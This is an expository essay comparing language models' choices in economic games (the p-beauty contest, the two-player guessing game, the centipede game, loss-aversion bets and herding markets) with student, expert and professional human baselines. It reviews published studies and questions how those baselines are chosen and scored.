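Alekseenko and colleagues tested different wordings of the prompt. In one version they replaced much of the text with synonyms. In another they turned the game into a challenge on a television show, where each contestant secretly puts between 0 and 100 stones into a pot. The winner, decided by the same rule as before, goes through to the next round.

The synonyms hardly affected GPT-4o's guess against the conference audience, which went from 20.52 to 20.62. In the television version, the guess fell to 7.64. This drop was about 20 times the standard error in the original test, and it took GPT-4o from slightly above the human baseline to far below it. Against students, the television version barely changed GPT-4o's guess (26.44 instead of 26.10).

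GPT-4o mini's average guess against students instead rose, from 23.74 to 32.40 with the synonyms and to 29.48 in the television version, both above the students' average of 29.31. The finding that all five models guess lower than students therefore also depends on the wording.

Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that the models' relative order and the overall interpretation held up. They name GPT-4o mini and Llama as the most sensitive to wording, and do not list GPT-4o's fall against the conference audience as an exception. The models' order by closeness to zero stayed broadly similar, but their order by distance from the winning number was less stable. In the television version against the conference audience, GPT-4o was nearest to the winning number, at a distance of 5.0, and Claude was second at 6.7.

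Besides changing the vocabulary, the television version gave the players something to win and made the textbook game harder to recognise, so the cause of GPT-4o's lower guess is uncertain. The new story might change people's guesses too, but the human averages come from the original experiments. A fair baseline for 7.64 would be a conference audience that had played the game with stones.

### Which models stand for "AI"

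Lu (2025), in *Game-theory behaviour of large language models*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion about how far models reason. Several types of language-model agent played the game in simulated groups and reasoned between level 0 and level 1 (guesses from 50 down to 33.3), which Lu judged shallower than the human results in earlier studies. When the agents played repeatedly, their guesses moved towards the equilibrium much as people's do.

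Differences between models could explain much of the disagreement. Alekseenko and colleagues also tested Llama models of five sizes, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Against first-year students, the models averaged, from smallest to largest, 49.78, 43.26, 43.37, 35.52 and 29.36. The averages for the four smaller models fall within the range that Lu found. The largest model's average was almost identical to the students' 29.31.

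The three smallest models guessed higher against the conference audience than against the students, so their guesses showed no sign of adjustment for better opponents. The 405-billion-parameter model lowered its guess to 11.59, about one point from the winning number and closer than any of the five models in the main comparison. Researchers use convenience samples of models as well as of people, and the choice of models can change the result. A study of only the smaller Llama models would have found AI less sophisticated than students, while the main study found the reverse.

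How a researcher runs a model can matter as much as the model's size. In his 2026 paper on level-k players, Teo tested models from the Qwen 2.5 family with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Each model guessed as one of 18 players and was given no description of the others. When Teo compressed the 3-billion-parameter model heavily, to four bits per parameter, its guesses averaged about 0.91, close to the equilibrium. At eight bits they averaged about 44.51, well above the average for Nagel's students. Teo treats the low figure as an artefact of compression, but a researcher who tested only the four-bit version could easily have mistaken it for a sign of deep reasoning.

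### Comparing whole distributions

Teo was mainly interested in how the guesses were distributed. Each Qwen model's guesses clustered at one or two numbers, whereas people's guesses spread over several levels of reasoning. The largest model answered 44.44 almost every time, even when Teo raised the setting that makes its output more random. This number is two-thirds of two-thirds of 100, which suggests that the model, unlike most of Nagel's students, started from the top of the range.

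The model's average of 44.44 is only 7.7 above that of Nagel's students, closer than any of Alekseenko and colleagues' five models came in the same game. But the model would be almost useless as a substitute for a class of students, because it would give the same answer for every student. Claude's 50 answers against first-years had a standard deviation of only 2.49, which suggests that a much more capable model has the same problem.

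More recent models still do not reproduce the distribution of human guesses. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, both from July 2026. The human data came from MobLab, an online platform for economic games with players in more than 50 countries. The paper measured the average distance that a model's first-round guesses would have to move to match the human distribution (the Wasserstein distance). This was 18.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 19.1 for Claude Opus 5, but 35.5 for both GPT-5.4 and the Terra version of GPT-5.6.

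The two GPT models probably answered zero, or something near it, almost every time, which would explain the last figure. If a model always answers zero, each of its guesses has to move by the full amount of a human guess to match it, so the distance equals the human average. An average of 35.5 would be very close to that of Nagel's students.

A model may play as if its opponents were perfect reasoners, yet predict people fairly well when asked about them. The prompt did not ask the models to imitate anyone, and it gave only the number of other players, without saying that they were human. When Huang and colleagues asked models to describe the distribution of people's choices, most general-purpose models came much closer to it. For the largest GPT-5.6 model, Sol, the average distance across the benchmark's games fell from 24.9 to 6.5.

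### Newer models against recorded human players

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 38 games. Scores for strategic depth, which combine results from the guessing game and several other games, ranged from 0.54 to 0.90, and Affonso concluded that this kind of competence is common to leading models. His only human figure for the guessing game is a first-round guess of "around 37", which again matches Nagel's students. Most of the games lasted ten rounds, and the models could see what had happened in earlier rounds. Nagel's students guessed lower when they had such feedback, so comparing these models with a first-round human average favours the models.

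Huang and colleagues tested more directly whether models can beat people at this game. They gave each model the results of earlier rounds and had it guess against the recorded choices of human players. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the older GPT-4.1 did best, winning 17 per cent of their sessions, while GPT-5.4 won 8 per cent. Knowledge of economics does not explain the gap, since GPT-5.4 correctly answered 95.6 per cent of questions from an economics olympiad and GPT-4.1 answered 78.4 per cent.

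A tendency to play the equilibrium may explain some of the models' losses. Five of the 14 general-purpose models had first-round distances above 33, which suggests they mostly guessed close to zero, and they won between 8 and 11 per cent of their sessions. Of the other nine, eight won between 12 and 17 per cent, and Llama 3.3 won 6 per cent. The evidence is indirect because the sessions include later rounds, when human guesses are lower and a guess near zero is less of a disadvantage.

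Whether 17 per cent is a good result depends on how many people were playing. In a group of six, an average player would win about 17 per cent of the time, so the best models would be no better than their opponents. In a group of 18, an average player would win less than 6 per cent of the time, and even GPT-5.4 would do better than most people. A win rate therefore needs a human baseline from groups of the same size.

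The benchmark also shows that a model can resemble people but rarely beat them. The model with the most human-like first guesses was a version of Socrates, a family of models that researchers had trained further on social science data. Its distance from the human distribution was 10.2, about half that of Claude Opus 5, but it won only 2 per cent of its sessions, the joint lowest rate of all 20 models.

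## The two-player guessing game, where zero is never the worse choice

A low guess in an 18-player game can come from careful reasoning or from a wrong belief about the other players. With only two players, the lower number always wins, so beliefs about the opponent do not matter.

The average of two different numbers is halfway between them. The target is two-thirds of that average, so it is below the halfway point and closer to the lower number, and the player who chose the lower number wins. For example, if one player picks 0 and the other picks 90, the average is 45 and the target is 30, which is 30 away from 0 and 60 away from 90.

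Zero is the lowest number allowed, so it beats every positive number and splits the prize with another zero. A positive number gets nothing against zero. Zero is therefore weakly dominant, meaning that other numbers can do equally well against some opponents (20 also beats 50), but none does better against any opponent.

Trying to hit the target exactly is a mistake, because the closer guess wins the same prize whether or not it is exact. Against an opponent who picks 50, a guess of 25 hits the target, since the average is 37.5 and two-thirds of that is 25. But zero would also have won, and 25 loses if the opponent picks 10. Accuracy would matter only under different rules, such as those of the formal model in *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025), where payoffs depend on distance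 from the target and the best reply is therefore half the opponent's number.

Grosskopf and Nagel used the two-player game to separate people who cannot reason further from people who doubt that others will, because in a larger group both may guess the same number. With two players, a perfectly rational person would choose zero whatever they expected of the opponent. A positive guess is therefore a mistake, at least if the player understood the rules and wanted to win.

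### How often students and conference audiences chose zero

Grosskopf and Nagel (2008) made the original comparison in *The two-person beauty contest*, testing 132 first-year students and 130 people recruited at conferences on decision-making in economics and psychology. About 10 per cent of the students and 37 per cent of the conference audience chose zero. The average guess was 35.57 among the students and 21.73 among the conference audience.

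Most of the difference between the two averages comes from the zeros. Among those who missed the dominant choice of zero, the experts in the audience guessed only slightly lower than the students, averaging about 34 compared with about 39.

The students guessed about 6 points higher than similar students did in the 18-player game. The conference audience guessed about 3 points higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. Anyone who noticed that zero is never the worse choice with two players should have guessed zero.

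In the 2007 working paper, 13 of the 132 students chose zero and 28 chose numbers above 50. Roughly 90 per cent of the students' choices were dominated, which Grosskopf and Nagel describe as "probably the highest amount ever observed in an experimental game". They admitted only first-years and recruited from different campuses for different sessions to keep out anyone who might know the game.

Trencsenyi and colleagues appear to have miscopied the conference audience's average, giving it as 27.73 instead of 21.73. The error lowers the audience's calculated level of reasoning from 2.06 to 1.45. They report that Claude 3.5 Haiku, which averaged 29.7, came close to the professionals and that the other models outperformed them. Compared with the correct figure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is close at 22.9, and Haiku is about 8 points too high.

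They also describe the audience as having extensive knowledge of game theory, and they told the models to act as professors with expertise in it. People at a conference on the psychology of decisions may not fit that description.

The same team's next study, *The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025), reports that 11.9 per cent of students and 37.7 per cent of experts chose zero, or 23.15 per cent of both groups together. These percentages fit 20 zeros among 168 students and 49 among 130 experts. The 36 extra students may be the 36 who, in the 2007 experiment, played four rounds of the many-player game before the two-player one. If so, the supposedly inexperienced student baseline includes people who had just played a very similar game.

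### What students learned in ten rounds

The 132 students stayed in the same pairs for ten rounds, and the prize for each round was 100 pesetas (about $0.64), or one euro in later sessions. Grosskopf and Nagel varied what they told the players after each round.

| Feedback after each round | Students | Chose zero in round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent's number, target and own winnings | 34 | 25 (74%) |
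| Own winnings only | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| None | 52 | 13 (25%) |

With full feedback, first-year students chose zero twice as often in round 10 as the conference audience did on its first attempt. Much of this learning seems to have been imitation. Players with full feedback switched to zero in the next round after only 18 of their 124 losses, and in 12 of those 18 cases they copied an opponent who had just won with it. One player worked out the game in round 7 and wrote, "It is always the lower number that wins and zero is the lowest possible." Scoring only the chosen number would give full marks both to this player and to their opponent, who chose zero in round 10 to see whether it would work for them too.

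Students with full feedback raised their guesses when they moved from the two-player game to the many-player game, which would be sensible for someone who understood that zero is dominant only in the two-player game. But students who played the games in the opposite order also tended to raise their guesses when they reached the two-player game. Grosskopf and Nagel concluded that most players had adapted to what they saw without understanding the dominance argument.

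### The models' averages and their zeros

Two of the 16 scenarios in the study by Alekseenko and colleagues are based on this game. In both, all five models guessed lower on average than the people, although the difference between GPT-4o mini and the conference audience was not statistically significant.

The paper does not give the share of zeros, but the averages and standard deviations limit how large it can be. Suppose a share z of a model's answers are zero and its overall average is m. The other answers must then average m/(1 − z), and the gap between them and the zeros produces a variance of at least m²z/(1 − z). If the actual variance of the answers is v, then

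z ≤ v / (v + m²).

Against the conference audience, Claude Sonnet 4's answers averaged 13.88, with a variance of about 35.4. The share of zeros can be no higher than 35.4 / (35.4 + 192.7) = 0.155, so at most 7 of its 50 answers were zero. The table gives the averages and the possible shares of zeros for all five models.

| Player | Average, students | Zeros, students | Average, audience | Zeros, audience |
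|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the original experiment | 35.57 | 10% | 21.73 | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21.70 | 0% | 13.88 | at most 14% |
| GPT-4o | 25.96 | at most 4% | 16.52 | at most 24% |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.60 | at most 2% | 19.54 | at most 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.58 | at most 2% | 5.54 | at most 50% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.66 | at most 20% | 0.88 | 72 to 96% |

Llama's range in the last column is narrow because its average was low. Forty-eight zeros and two answers of 22 would produce exactly the reported average and standard deviation.

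All five models guessed lower against the conference audience than against the students. Alekseenko and colleagues counted this as a success, as one of their six checks that the models adapt in the expected direction. But in a two-player game, zero is never the worse choice against either group. A model that played the game correctly would choose zero against both and fail the check.

### People scored on their number, models on their explanation

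Alekseenko and colleagues had GPT-4o read the explanations to test whether the models had found the dominant choice. An answer passed only if it explained that zero is at least as good as any other number, whatever the opponent picks. Calling zero the Nash equilibrium was not enough. None of the 500 answers passed, and the researchers conclude that language models fail to identify dominant strategies.

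The human figures of 10 and 37 per cent come from an easier test, which required only that the person choose zero. Llama passed that test far more often than the conference audience did. The paper's statement that all the models "failed to play a dominant strategy" is therefore wrong for Llama, at least in comparison with this audience.

The verdict on Llama's understanding is probably still right. Llama gave at most 10 zeros in 50 answers against the students, although zero could not lose there either. Its average guess against the conference audience was also almost the same with 18 players (0.72) as with two (0.88). This suggests that it chose zero because it predicted that experts would reason all the way to zero, and zero happened to be the right choice in the two-player game.

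People can also make the right choice through faulty reasoning. Rydval, Ortmann and Ostatnicky (2009), in *Three very simple games and what it takes to solve them*, looked at people's choices and reported reasoning in three simple guessing games with dominant choices. About a third reported reasoning consistent with dominance, and all of them made dominant choices. Nearly two-thirds reported reasoning inconsistent with it, yet a quarter of these made dominant choices too.

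About one-half of people therefore succeeded when judged by their choices, but only one-third when judged by their explanations. If the conference audience showed the same gap, a test of explanations would give a figure well below 37 per cent, though probably still above the models' zero. Grosskopf and Nagel asked their students to write down a reason for every choice, so researchers could score those students and the models in the same way.

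### When the average and the share of zeros disagree

All five models had average guesses closer to the equilibrium than the students did. However, four of the five chose zero less often than the students, and Llama may have chosen it more or less often. The conference audience had a higher average than Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini but chose zero more often than any of them. The averages therefore suggest that the models are more sophisticated than people, but counting dominant choices suggests the opposite for most of these models. The gaps between the models and the students are only a few answers in 50, so Claude's gap from the conference audience is stronger evidence.

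The two measures disagree because people's guesses are widely spread. A person who sees the solution chooses zero, while others pick 50 or more and pull the average up. The models tend to choose low positive numbers, so their average is low but few of their answers are correct. None of the four models in the first study by Trencsenyi and colleagues ever chose zero, even though GPT-4o's guesses averaged 11.2.

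Their later study also included a learning algorithm from economics, whose guesses averaged 11.19 and were never zero. The human comparison group averaged 29.05, and 23 per cent of them chose zero. Against a random member of that group, a player who always chose zero would win 77 per cent of games and tie the rest, earning about 88 per cent of the prize money. A guess of 11 could earn at most 77 per cent, because it loses to every zero. It would probably still earn more than a typical member of the group, who would earn half. A low average guess can therefore go with frequent wins without showing that the player has found the best choice.

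Small changes in how researchers run a model can also move it from below both human baselines to above them. Trencsenyi and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 12 set-ups, and it chose zero, the dominant choice, between 0 and 52 times per 100. With a plain description of the game it chose zero twice, less often than first-year students. When the prompt also made it answer three questions (what kind of situation this is, what kind of person it is, and what such a person should do), it chose zero 52 times, more often than a conference audience.

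When the model had to predict the opponent's guess before choosing its own, it chose zero only 8 times on the same three questions. Predicting opponents' guesses is useful with 18 players but unnecessary with two, and here it may have distracted the model from the simpler solution.

People's answers also depend on how the game is presented. Chou, McConnell and colleagues (2008), in *The control of game form recognition in experiments*, found that many people who do not choose zero have not understood how the choices lead to wins and losses. When they presented a simple equivalent of the game in a familiar setting, people chose the dominant option. The 10 and 37 per cent may therefore measure how well people understood the instructions as well as how well they reason.

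A familiar setting had mixed effects on the models. In the television version used by Alekseenko and colleagues, Llama's average against the conference audience was exactly 0.00, so all 50 of its answers were zero. Gemini's average fell from 5.54 to 1.22. Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini all guessed higher than before, with GPT-4o mini rising from 19.54 to 27.56. Players in the story still had to guess a fraction of an average, so the setting made it no more obvious that the lower number wins.

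## Whether experts are more rational than students: chess players, traders and managers

In the two-player guessing game, people at conferences on decision-making chose the dominant number nearly four times as often as first-year students did. But experiments with chess players, traders and managers give little support to a general rule that experts are a stricter baseline than students, so an AI system that beats experts may not have passed a harder test.

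### The centipede game

Two players take turns to stop the game or continue it, and the total amount of money doubles each time someone continues. Whoever stops takes the larger share. The economist Robert Rosenthal introduced the game in 1981, and both of the chess studies below used these payoffs:

| Round | Who decides | First player gets, if the game stops here | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
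| 1 | First player | $4 | $1 |
| 2 | Second player | $2 | $8 |
| 3 | First player | $16 | $4 |
| 4 | Second player | $8 | $32 |
| 5 | First player | $64 | $16 |
| 6 | Second player | $32 | $128 |
| Nobody stops | | $256 | $64 |

Backward induction means solving a game from its last move. In round 6, the second player should stop, because stopping pays them $128 and continuing pays $64. The first player can foresee this in round 5 and should stop there for $64, because continuing would leave them with $32. The same comparison applies in every earlier round, so if both players reason this way, the first player stops immediately. The two players then receive a total of $5, when the game could have paid them $320.

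Students rarely stop that early. Chess players seem much more likely to, since they are practised at working out what an opponent will do several moves ahead. Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009), in *Field centipedes*, had highly ranked chess players play the game against each other and found that 69 per cent of the first players stopped immediately, including all the Grandmasters, who hold the highest title in chess.

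Causal Methods' *Are Chess Players More Rational than the Rest of the Population?* (2020), a teaching page that uses the original data, puts the student figure at 7.5 per cent, while Futility Closet's *The Centipede Game* (2013) gives 3 per cent. The higher figure probably comes from students who played once, and the lower from laboratory sessions in which people played ten times. The chess players look far more rational than the students on either figure.

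### Chess players who did not stop

In *Checkmate*, Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009) repeated the experiment with 206 players at two tournaments in Chicago and Philadelphia and got almost the opposite result. The table shows how many first players stopped in round 1. Palacios-Huerta and Volij's figures by chess title come from the data on the Causal Methods page, and the figure for their other players follows from the overall 69 per cent.

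| First player's title | Palacios-Huerta and Volij | Levitt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster | 26 of 26 | 0 of 16 |
| International Master | 22 of 29 | 0 of 12 |
| Master | 11 of 15 | 2 of 32 |
| Other | about 61% of 141 | 2 of 42 |
| All | 69% of 211 | 4 of 102 |

An AI system that stopped immediately in half its games would therefore be less rational than the chess players in the first study and far more rational than those in the second, although both groups could accurately be labelled "expert chess players".

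Stopping immediately also earned less in the American tournaments. First players who continued earned an average of $44.85, compared with the $4 they would have received by stopping. About 45 per cent of the games reached round 5. Of the 19 second players who reached round 6, seven continued even then, which cost them $64 for certain and gave the other player an extra $224. A mistake about the opponent cannot explain that choice. Those seven probably either wanted to reward the other player for trusting them or had not looked closely at the payoffs.

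Even at the first set of tournaments, it is not clear that stopping paid best. Suppose the first player continues once and plans to stop in round 3. This earns $2 if the opponent stops in round 2 and $16 otherwise. If p is the probability that the opponent stops, continuing has the higher expected profit when

2p + 16(1 − p) > 4,

which is true whenever p is below 6/7, or about 86 per cent. Eleven International and Federation Masters continued in round 1. Their opponents stopped eight of these games in round 2, and the masters stopped the other three in round 3, for average earnings of $5.82. Eleven games are too few to settle the matter, and someone who dislikes risk could reasonably prefer a certain $4. But the Grandmasters' perfect record is a record of equilibrium play, and they may have given up a little money to achieve it.

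### Skill at backward induction and early stopping

To find out whether the players who continued were bad at backward induction, Levitt and colleagues had the same people play Race to 100. Two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever brings the total to exactly 100 wins $10. A player who leaves the total at 90 is sure to win, because the opponent can only raise it to between 91 and 99. The same is true of 80, 70 and every other multiple of ten, so the second player can always win by bringing the total to 10 and then to each following multiple of ten. This strategy works against any opponent, so the right move doesn't depend on trust or beliefs about the other player.

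In 57 per cent of the pairs, one player reached 10 and made no mistakes afterwards. Levitt and colleagues also ran a version in which players could add any number from 1 to 10. The winning totals are 1, 12, 23 and so on up to 89, so the first player wins by starting with 1. Only 13 per cent of the pairs solved this version at the first opportunity. The reasoning is the same, but multiples of ten are much easier to spot. Titles made less difference than one might expect. In the easier version, half of the Grandmasters found the solution at the first opportunity, compared with 37 per cent of untitled players rated below 2,000.

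Fifteen players made no mistakes in either version. Ten of them moved first in the centipede game, and none stopped in round 1. Over the whole game, the fifteen stopped on 5 of their 32 turns, or 16 per cent. The 87 players who solved neither version before the last winning total stopped on 28 of 184 turns, or 15 per cent. Players with intermediate skill stopped more often than either group, on about three turns in ten. Levitt and colleagues concluded that the centipede game is a poor test of backward induction. Fifteen people are a small group, but if players continued mainly because they failed to reason backwards, the best reasoners should have stopped more often than the worst.

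### What could explain the disagreement

The extra games do not seem to explain the gap. Levitt and colleagues' players faced the same partner in all three games, but nobody knew in advance that more games would follow, and among the pairs who played the centipede game first, only 1.9 per cent stopped in round 1. The weaker players in the American sample cannot explain the gap either, because it is widest among Grandmasters.

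Palacios-Huerta and Volij attribute their result to what chess players believe about one another. A player who can solve the game still has reason to continue if there is more than about a one-in-seven chance that the opponent will continue too. Stopping therefore requires confidence in the opponent's rationality. Their laboratory sessions support this explanation. Games ended immediately about ten times as often when students faced chess players as when they faced other students. The students were no more skilled in those games, so their expectations about their opponents must have changed. Chess players also stopped less often against students than against each other.

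In the American experiment, the anonymous players probably assumed that they were facing another chess player, but nobody told them so. This might have left them with a little more doubt about their opponents, but that seems a small difference to explain a fall from 100 per cent of Grandmasters to none.

Levitt and colleagues suggest that tournament players are used to cooperating. Some agree on a draw before a game late in the tournament when it suits both of them, or arrange to split the prize money 60–40 whoever wins. One Grandmaster, whose game went to the end, explained that he would stop against an enemy but could trust this opponent, who was his friend. These habits could explain the disagreement between the two studies only if they were weaker at the Spanish tournaments in the first study, or if something there made players less likely to think of them. Fréchette, who reviewed both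 studies, found no easy way to reconcile them and suspected that the difference came from details of how the researchers ran them.

Fréchette also describes two studies of chess players in the guessing game. In one, the winning number was 21.43, close to the usual result for students, and the Grandmasters guessed slightly higher than the average player. In the other, chess players did about as badly as students, even in the two-player game and even when strong players knew their opponents were also strong. Game theorists choose zero more often in the many-player game, but they have studied games of this kind. He tentatively concludes that chess players' expertise is mainly in playing chess.

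Students also vary. In a version of the centipede game where the total amount of money never grows, students at the California Institute of Technology stopped very quickly, according to the institute's magazine, Engineering & Science (1994). The magazine plotted results from students at another college because too few Caltech games lasted long enough to show a pattern.

### Traders who react more strongly to losses

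The centipede game was new to the chess players, but professional traders make decisions about gains and losses all day, so they should make fewer mistakes with them. Myopic loss aversion can affect these decisions. It is the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, combined with the habit of judging each bet separately instead of as part of a series. Economists proposed it to explain why investors hold bonds even though shares have earned far more over the long run.

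Consider a bet of 100 units that gains 250 with a probability of one-third and loses the 100 otherwise. Its expected profit is 250/3 − 200/3, or about 16.7 units. Now suppose that someone gives losses 1.4 times the weight of gains. To this person, the bet is worth

(1/3 × 250) − 1.4 × (2/3 × 100) = −10,

so they turn it down. If they consider three such bets together, there are four possible totals: a gain of 750 (probability 1/27), a gain of 400 (6/27), a gain of 50 (12/27) or a loss of 300 (8/27). The gains contribute 138.9 and the losses 88.9, so the series is worth 138.9 − 1.4 × 88.9, or about +14.4. The same person accepts three bets together after refusing each one alone, because the chance of seeing a loss has fallen from 67 to 30 per cent. This reversal happens for any loss weight between 1.25 and 1.56.

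Haigh and List (2002), in *Do Professional Traders Exhibit Myopic Loss Aversion?*, offered this bet to 64 undergraduates at the University of Maryland and 54 people from the trading floor of the Chicago Board of Trade. The researchers expected the traders to show much less of the bias. Everyone had 100 units in each of nine rounds and chose how many to bet. In one condition, people chose a bet and saw the result every round. In the other, they set one bet for three rounds at a time and saw only the combined result.

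| Group | Average bet, one round at a time | Average bet, three rounds at a time | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 50.9 | 62.5 | 11.6 |
| Traders | about 45 | about 75 | about 30 |

The change in presentation affected the traders more than twice as much as the students. It also affected how much the traders bet from their earlier winnings. They risked about 60 per cent of those winnings when betting in blocks of three rounds, but less than 40 per cent when betting on single rounds.

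Whether the traders were less rational than the students depends on the measure. The students were more consistent between the two presentations. But each unit bet earns one-sixth of a unit on average, so the traders had a higher expected profit when betting on three rounds at a time, about 12.5 units a round compared with 10.4 for the students. When betting on single rounds, the traders' expected profit was about 7.5 units and the students' about 8.5, a difference that was not statistically significant.

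The traders' stakes were four times as high, to allow for their higher pay. Haigh and List also counted brokers, clerks and exchange employees such as market reporters as "traders". They found no significant difference between these types, and those not trading at the time had spent an average of about nine years on the floor. Still, an AI study that cites these figures for "professional traders" would describe a more mixed group than readers are likely to imagine. The bias does not seem confined to artificial bets, since *Myopic Loss Aversion*, a short account of a later field experiment, also reports it among professional traders.

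### The pattern across 13 studies

Fréchette compared 13 studies that gave professionals and undergraduates the same kind of laboratory task. In nine of them, the two groups reacted similarly. Where they differed, the professionals were more often than not further from the theory's predictions than the students were. For example, finance professionals in a herding experiment were slightly worse than students at combining the available information.

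Professional habits often explain the difference. In a 1985 experiment, nine experienced wool buyers and nine second-year economics students bid in an auction much like the ones the buyers attended for work. The students made much more money. Prices fell sharply during each session, but seven of the nine buyers said they had not noticed. Real wool varies in quality, so buyers learn to ignore price differences within a day, but every unit in the experiment was identical.

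Construction executives also fell for the winner's curse, in which the winning bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the value of the prize. Researchers later interviewed them and found that their industry had arrangements that limited the damage, so they could run successful businesses without the skill that the experiment tested.

There are exceptions. Professional lobbyists came closer to equilibrium than students when deciding what to tell a policymaker, and executives on an MBA course reached good results sooner than undergraduates when managing a team. Sports-card dealers who traded often did not show the endowment effect, the tendency to value something more because one owns it. However, in another experiment, three rounds of forced trading removed the effect in ordinary subjects, so what the dealers learned from years in the market may be something people can learn quickly.

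Skill may not carry over even between two abstract games. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015), in *On the persistence of strategic sophistication*, estimated how many steps ahead each person reasoned in two families of games and found no correlation between the two estimates. Separate tests of strategic reasoning also generally failed to predict how far ahead people reasoned in the games.

Describing a human baseline as "expert" is therefore not very informative unless the researcher also names the task. If an AI system is meant to advise wool buyers, they are the right people to compare it with, even if students earn more in the laboratory. But the wool buyers' results are not an upper limit on human performance, since a system that beats them may still do worse than the students. For a study of backward induction, results in a game like Race to 100 would be a better basis for selecting people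 than chess titles.

### Managers and realistic wording

Experts may also need to recognise the task before their experience can help. Cooper, Kagel and colleagues (1999), in *Gaming Against Managers in Incentive Systems*, tested this with Chinese students and managers from China's textile industry. Their game modelled a familiar problem in a planned economy. A firm knows how productive it is, but the central planner sees only its output and then sets an easy or a tough target. A productive firm that produces a lot will probably get a tough target, so the strategic choice is to produce less and pass for an unproductive firm.

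Each person played 36 games, switching between the two roles every six games. In some sessions the instructions used neutral terms, and in others they referred to firms, productivity and contracts. The rules and payoffs were the same.

At first, most of the productive firms in both groups chose the output that would have been best if the planner did not react. They gradually learned to hide their productivity, but many still did not hide it in the last 12 games. Realistic wording made almost no difference to students playing firms, but it led managers to play more strategically as firms in the later games and, as planners, to distinguish more sharply between high and low output when setting targets.

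Higher pay does not explain this difference. The managers earned five times the students' standard rate, but Cooper and colleagues also paid some students the higher rate. Those students played more strategically at the start, but by the end they played no differently from the students on standard pay.

The neutral version therefore gives a baseline for how managers handle an unfamiliar puzzle, while the realistic version comes closer to showing how they make decisions at work. Comparing an AI system that reads about firms and contracts with managers who read neutral instructions would put the managers at a disadvantage. The same mismatch would matter much less for students, but it could still matter for the AI system, as it did for GPT-4o in the guessing game. To find out whether a system reasons better than managers, researchers would need to test both the system and the managers on both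 wordings and compare the results within each wording.

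## Herding: language models compared with financial professionals

Investors herd when they copy other people's trades and ignore what they know themselves. In a Federal Reserve working paper, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested whether language models herd less than people. They chose finance professionals as the human baseline because professionals, not students, move real markets. Depending on the version of the market, the models made "rational" decisions in 61 to 97 per cent of cases and the professionals in 46 to 51 per cent. In the main version, a student baseline would have given almost exactly the same result, and the choice of baseline matters much less than the definition of "rational".

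### How the market works

The experiment comes from *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Cipriani and Guarino, 2009), in which 32 people from financial institutions in London traded in groups of eight. An asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability, and nobody knows which. Each trader gets a private signal, white for 100 or blue for 0, that is right 70 per cent of the time. The traders take turns to buy one unit, sell one unit or abstain, and everyone sees each decision. After each trade, a computer sets the price to the asset's expected value, given all the trades so far.

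The price starts at 50. If the first trader buys, the computer infers that the signal was white, and Bayes' rule gives the new price:

100 × (0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 70.

A second purchase raises the price to 84.5. If the third trader has a blue signal, it cancels out one of the two white signals, so the trader values the asset at 70 and should sell. With a white signal, the trader would value it at 92.7 and should buy. As long as earlier traders followed their signals, the price already includes everything their trades revealed, so later traders should always follow their own signals, and herding is never profitable in this market.

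Herding can be profitable if the price stays at 50. After two purchases, a trader with a blue signal still values the asset at 70 and should buy, as should every later trader, whatever their signal. This is an information cascade, a run of decisions in which people ignore their own information because of what others did before them.

Cipriani and Guarino also ran a version between these two extremes. The traders learned that news about the asset is rare and that, without news, trades are random. The computer therefore gives each trade little weight, and by Hansen and Lee's formula two purchases raise the price only to 57.9. But a trader who has received a signal knows that there is news, and so gives the earlier purchases more weight. Even with a blue signal, this trader values the asset at 68.6 and should buy.

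### Four models and 32 professionals

Before learning their signal, the professionals said what they would do if it was white and what they would do if it was blue. Hansen and Lee count a decision as rational only if the trader would buy on white and sell on blue. They gave similar instructions to four models that are now outdated: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. Each market consisted of eight copies of one model. The table gives the percentage of decisions of each type, averaged over the four models. In the "standard" market, every trader has a signal and the price moves fully with each trade.

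| Decision | Professionals, standard | Models, standard | Professionals, rare news | Models, rare news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy on white, sell on blue ("rational") | 45.7 | 61.0 | 50.9 | 97.4 |
| Follow one signal, abstain on the other | 19.6 | 29.5 | 20.1 | 2.6 |
| Make the same trade on both | 19.0 | 9.4 | 12.0 | 0 |
| Abstain on both | 12.3 | 0.1 | 16.5 | 0 |
| Trade against both | 3.4 | 0 | under 1 | 0 |

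Hansen and Lee report cascades in 0 to 9 per cent of the models' decisions and around 20 per cent of the professionals'. The figure for professionals matches only the standard market, where they made the same trade on both signals in 19 per cent of decisions, compared with 12 per cent with rare news. If abstaining on both signals also counts as a cascade, these rates rise to 31 per cent in the standard market and 29 per cent with rare news.

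A cascade in this sense can be herding or contrarian behaviour, since a trader who would buy on either signal might be following earlier buyers or betting against earlier sellers. All of the models' cascades in the standard market were contrarian. Hansen and Lee could not separate the professionals' 19 per cent into the two types, but Cipriani and Guarino found that the professionals seldom herded in the standard market and that some were contrarians. In both markets, the professionals departed from the rule more often by abstaining than by making the same trade on both signals. The gap in "rational" decisions is therefore poor evidence that the models and the professionals differ in how much they herd.

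The models also varied widely around the average. In the standard market, Llama 3 made rational decisions 98 per cent of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 71 per cent, but the figure was only 38 per cent for Nova Pro and 37 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A study of only the last two would have found models less rational than professionals.

### Whether students would have changed the result

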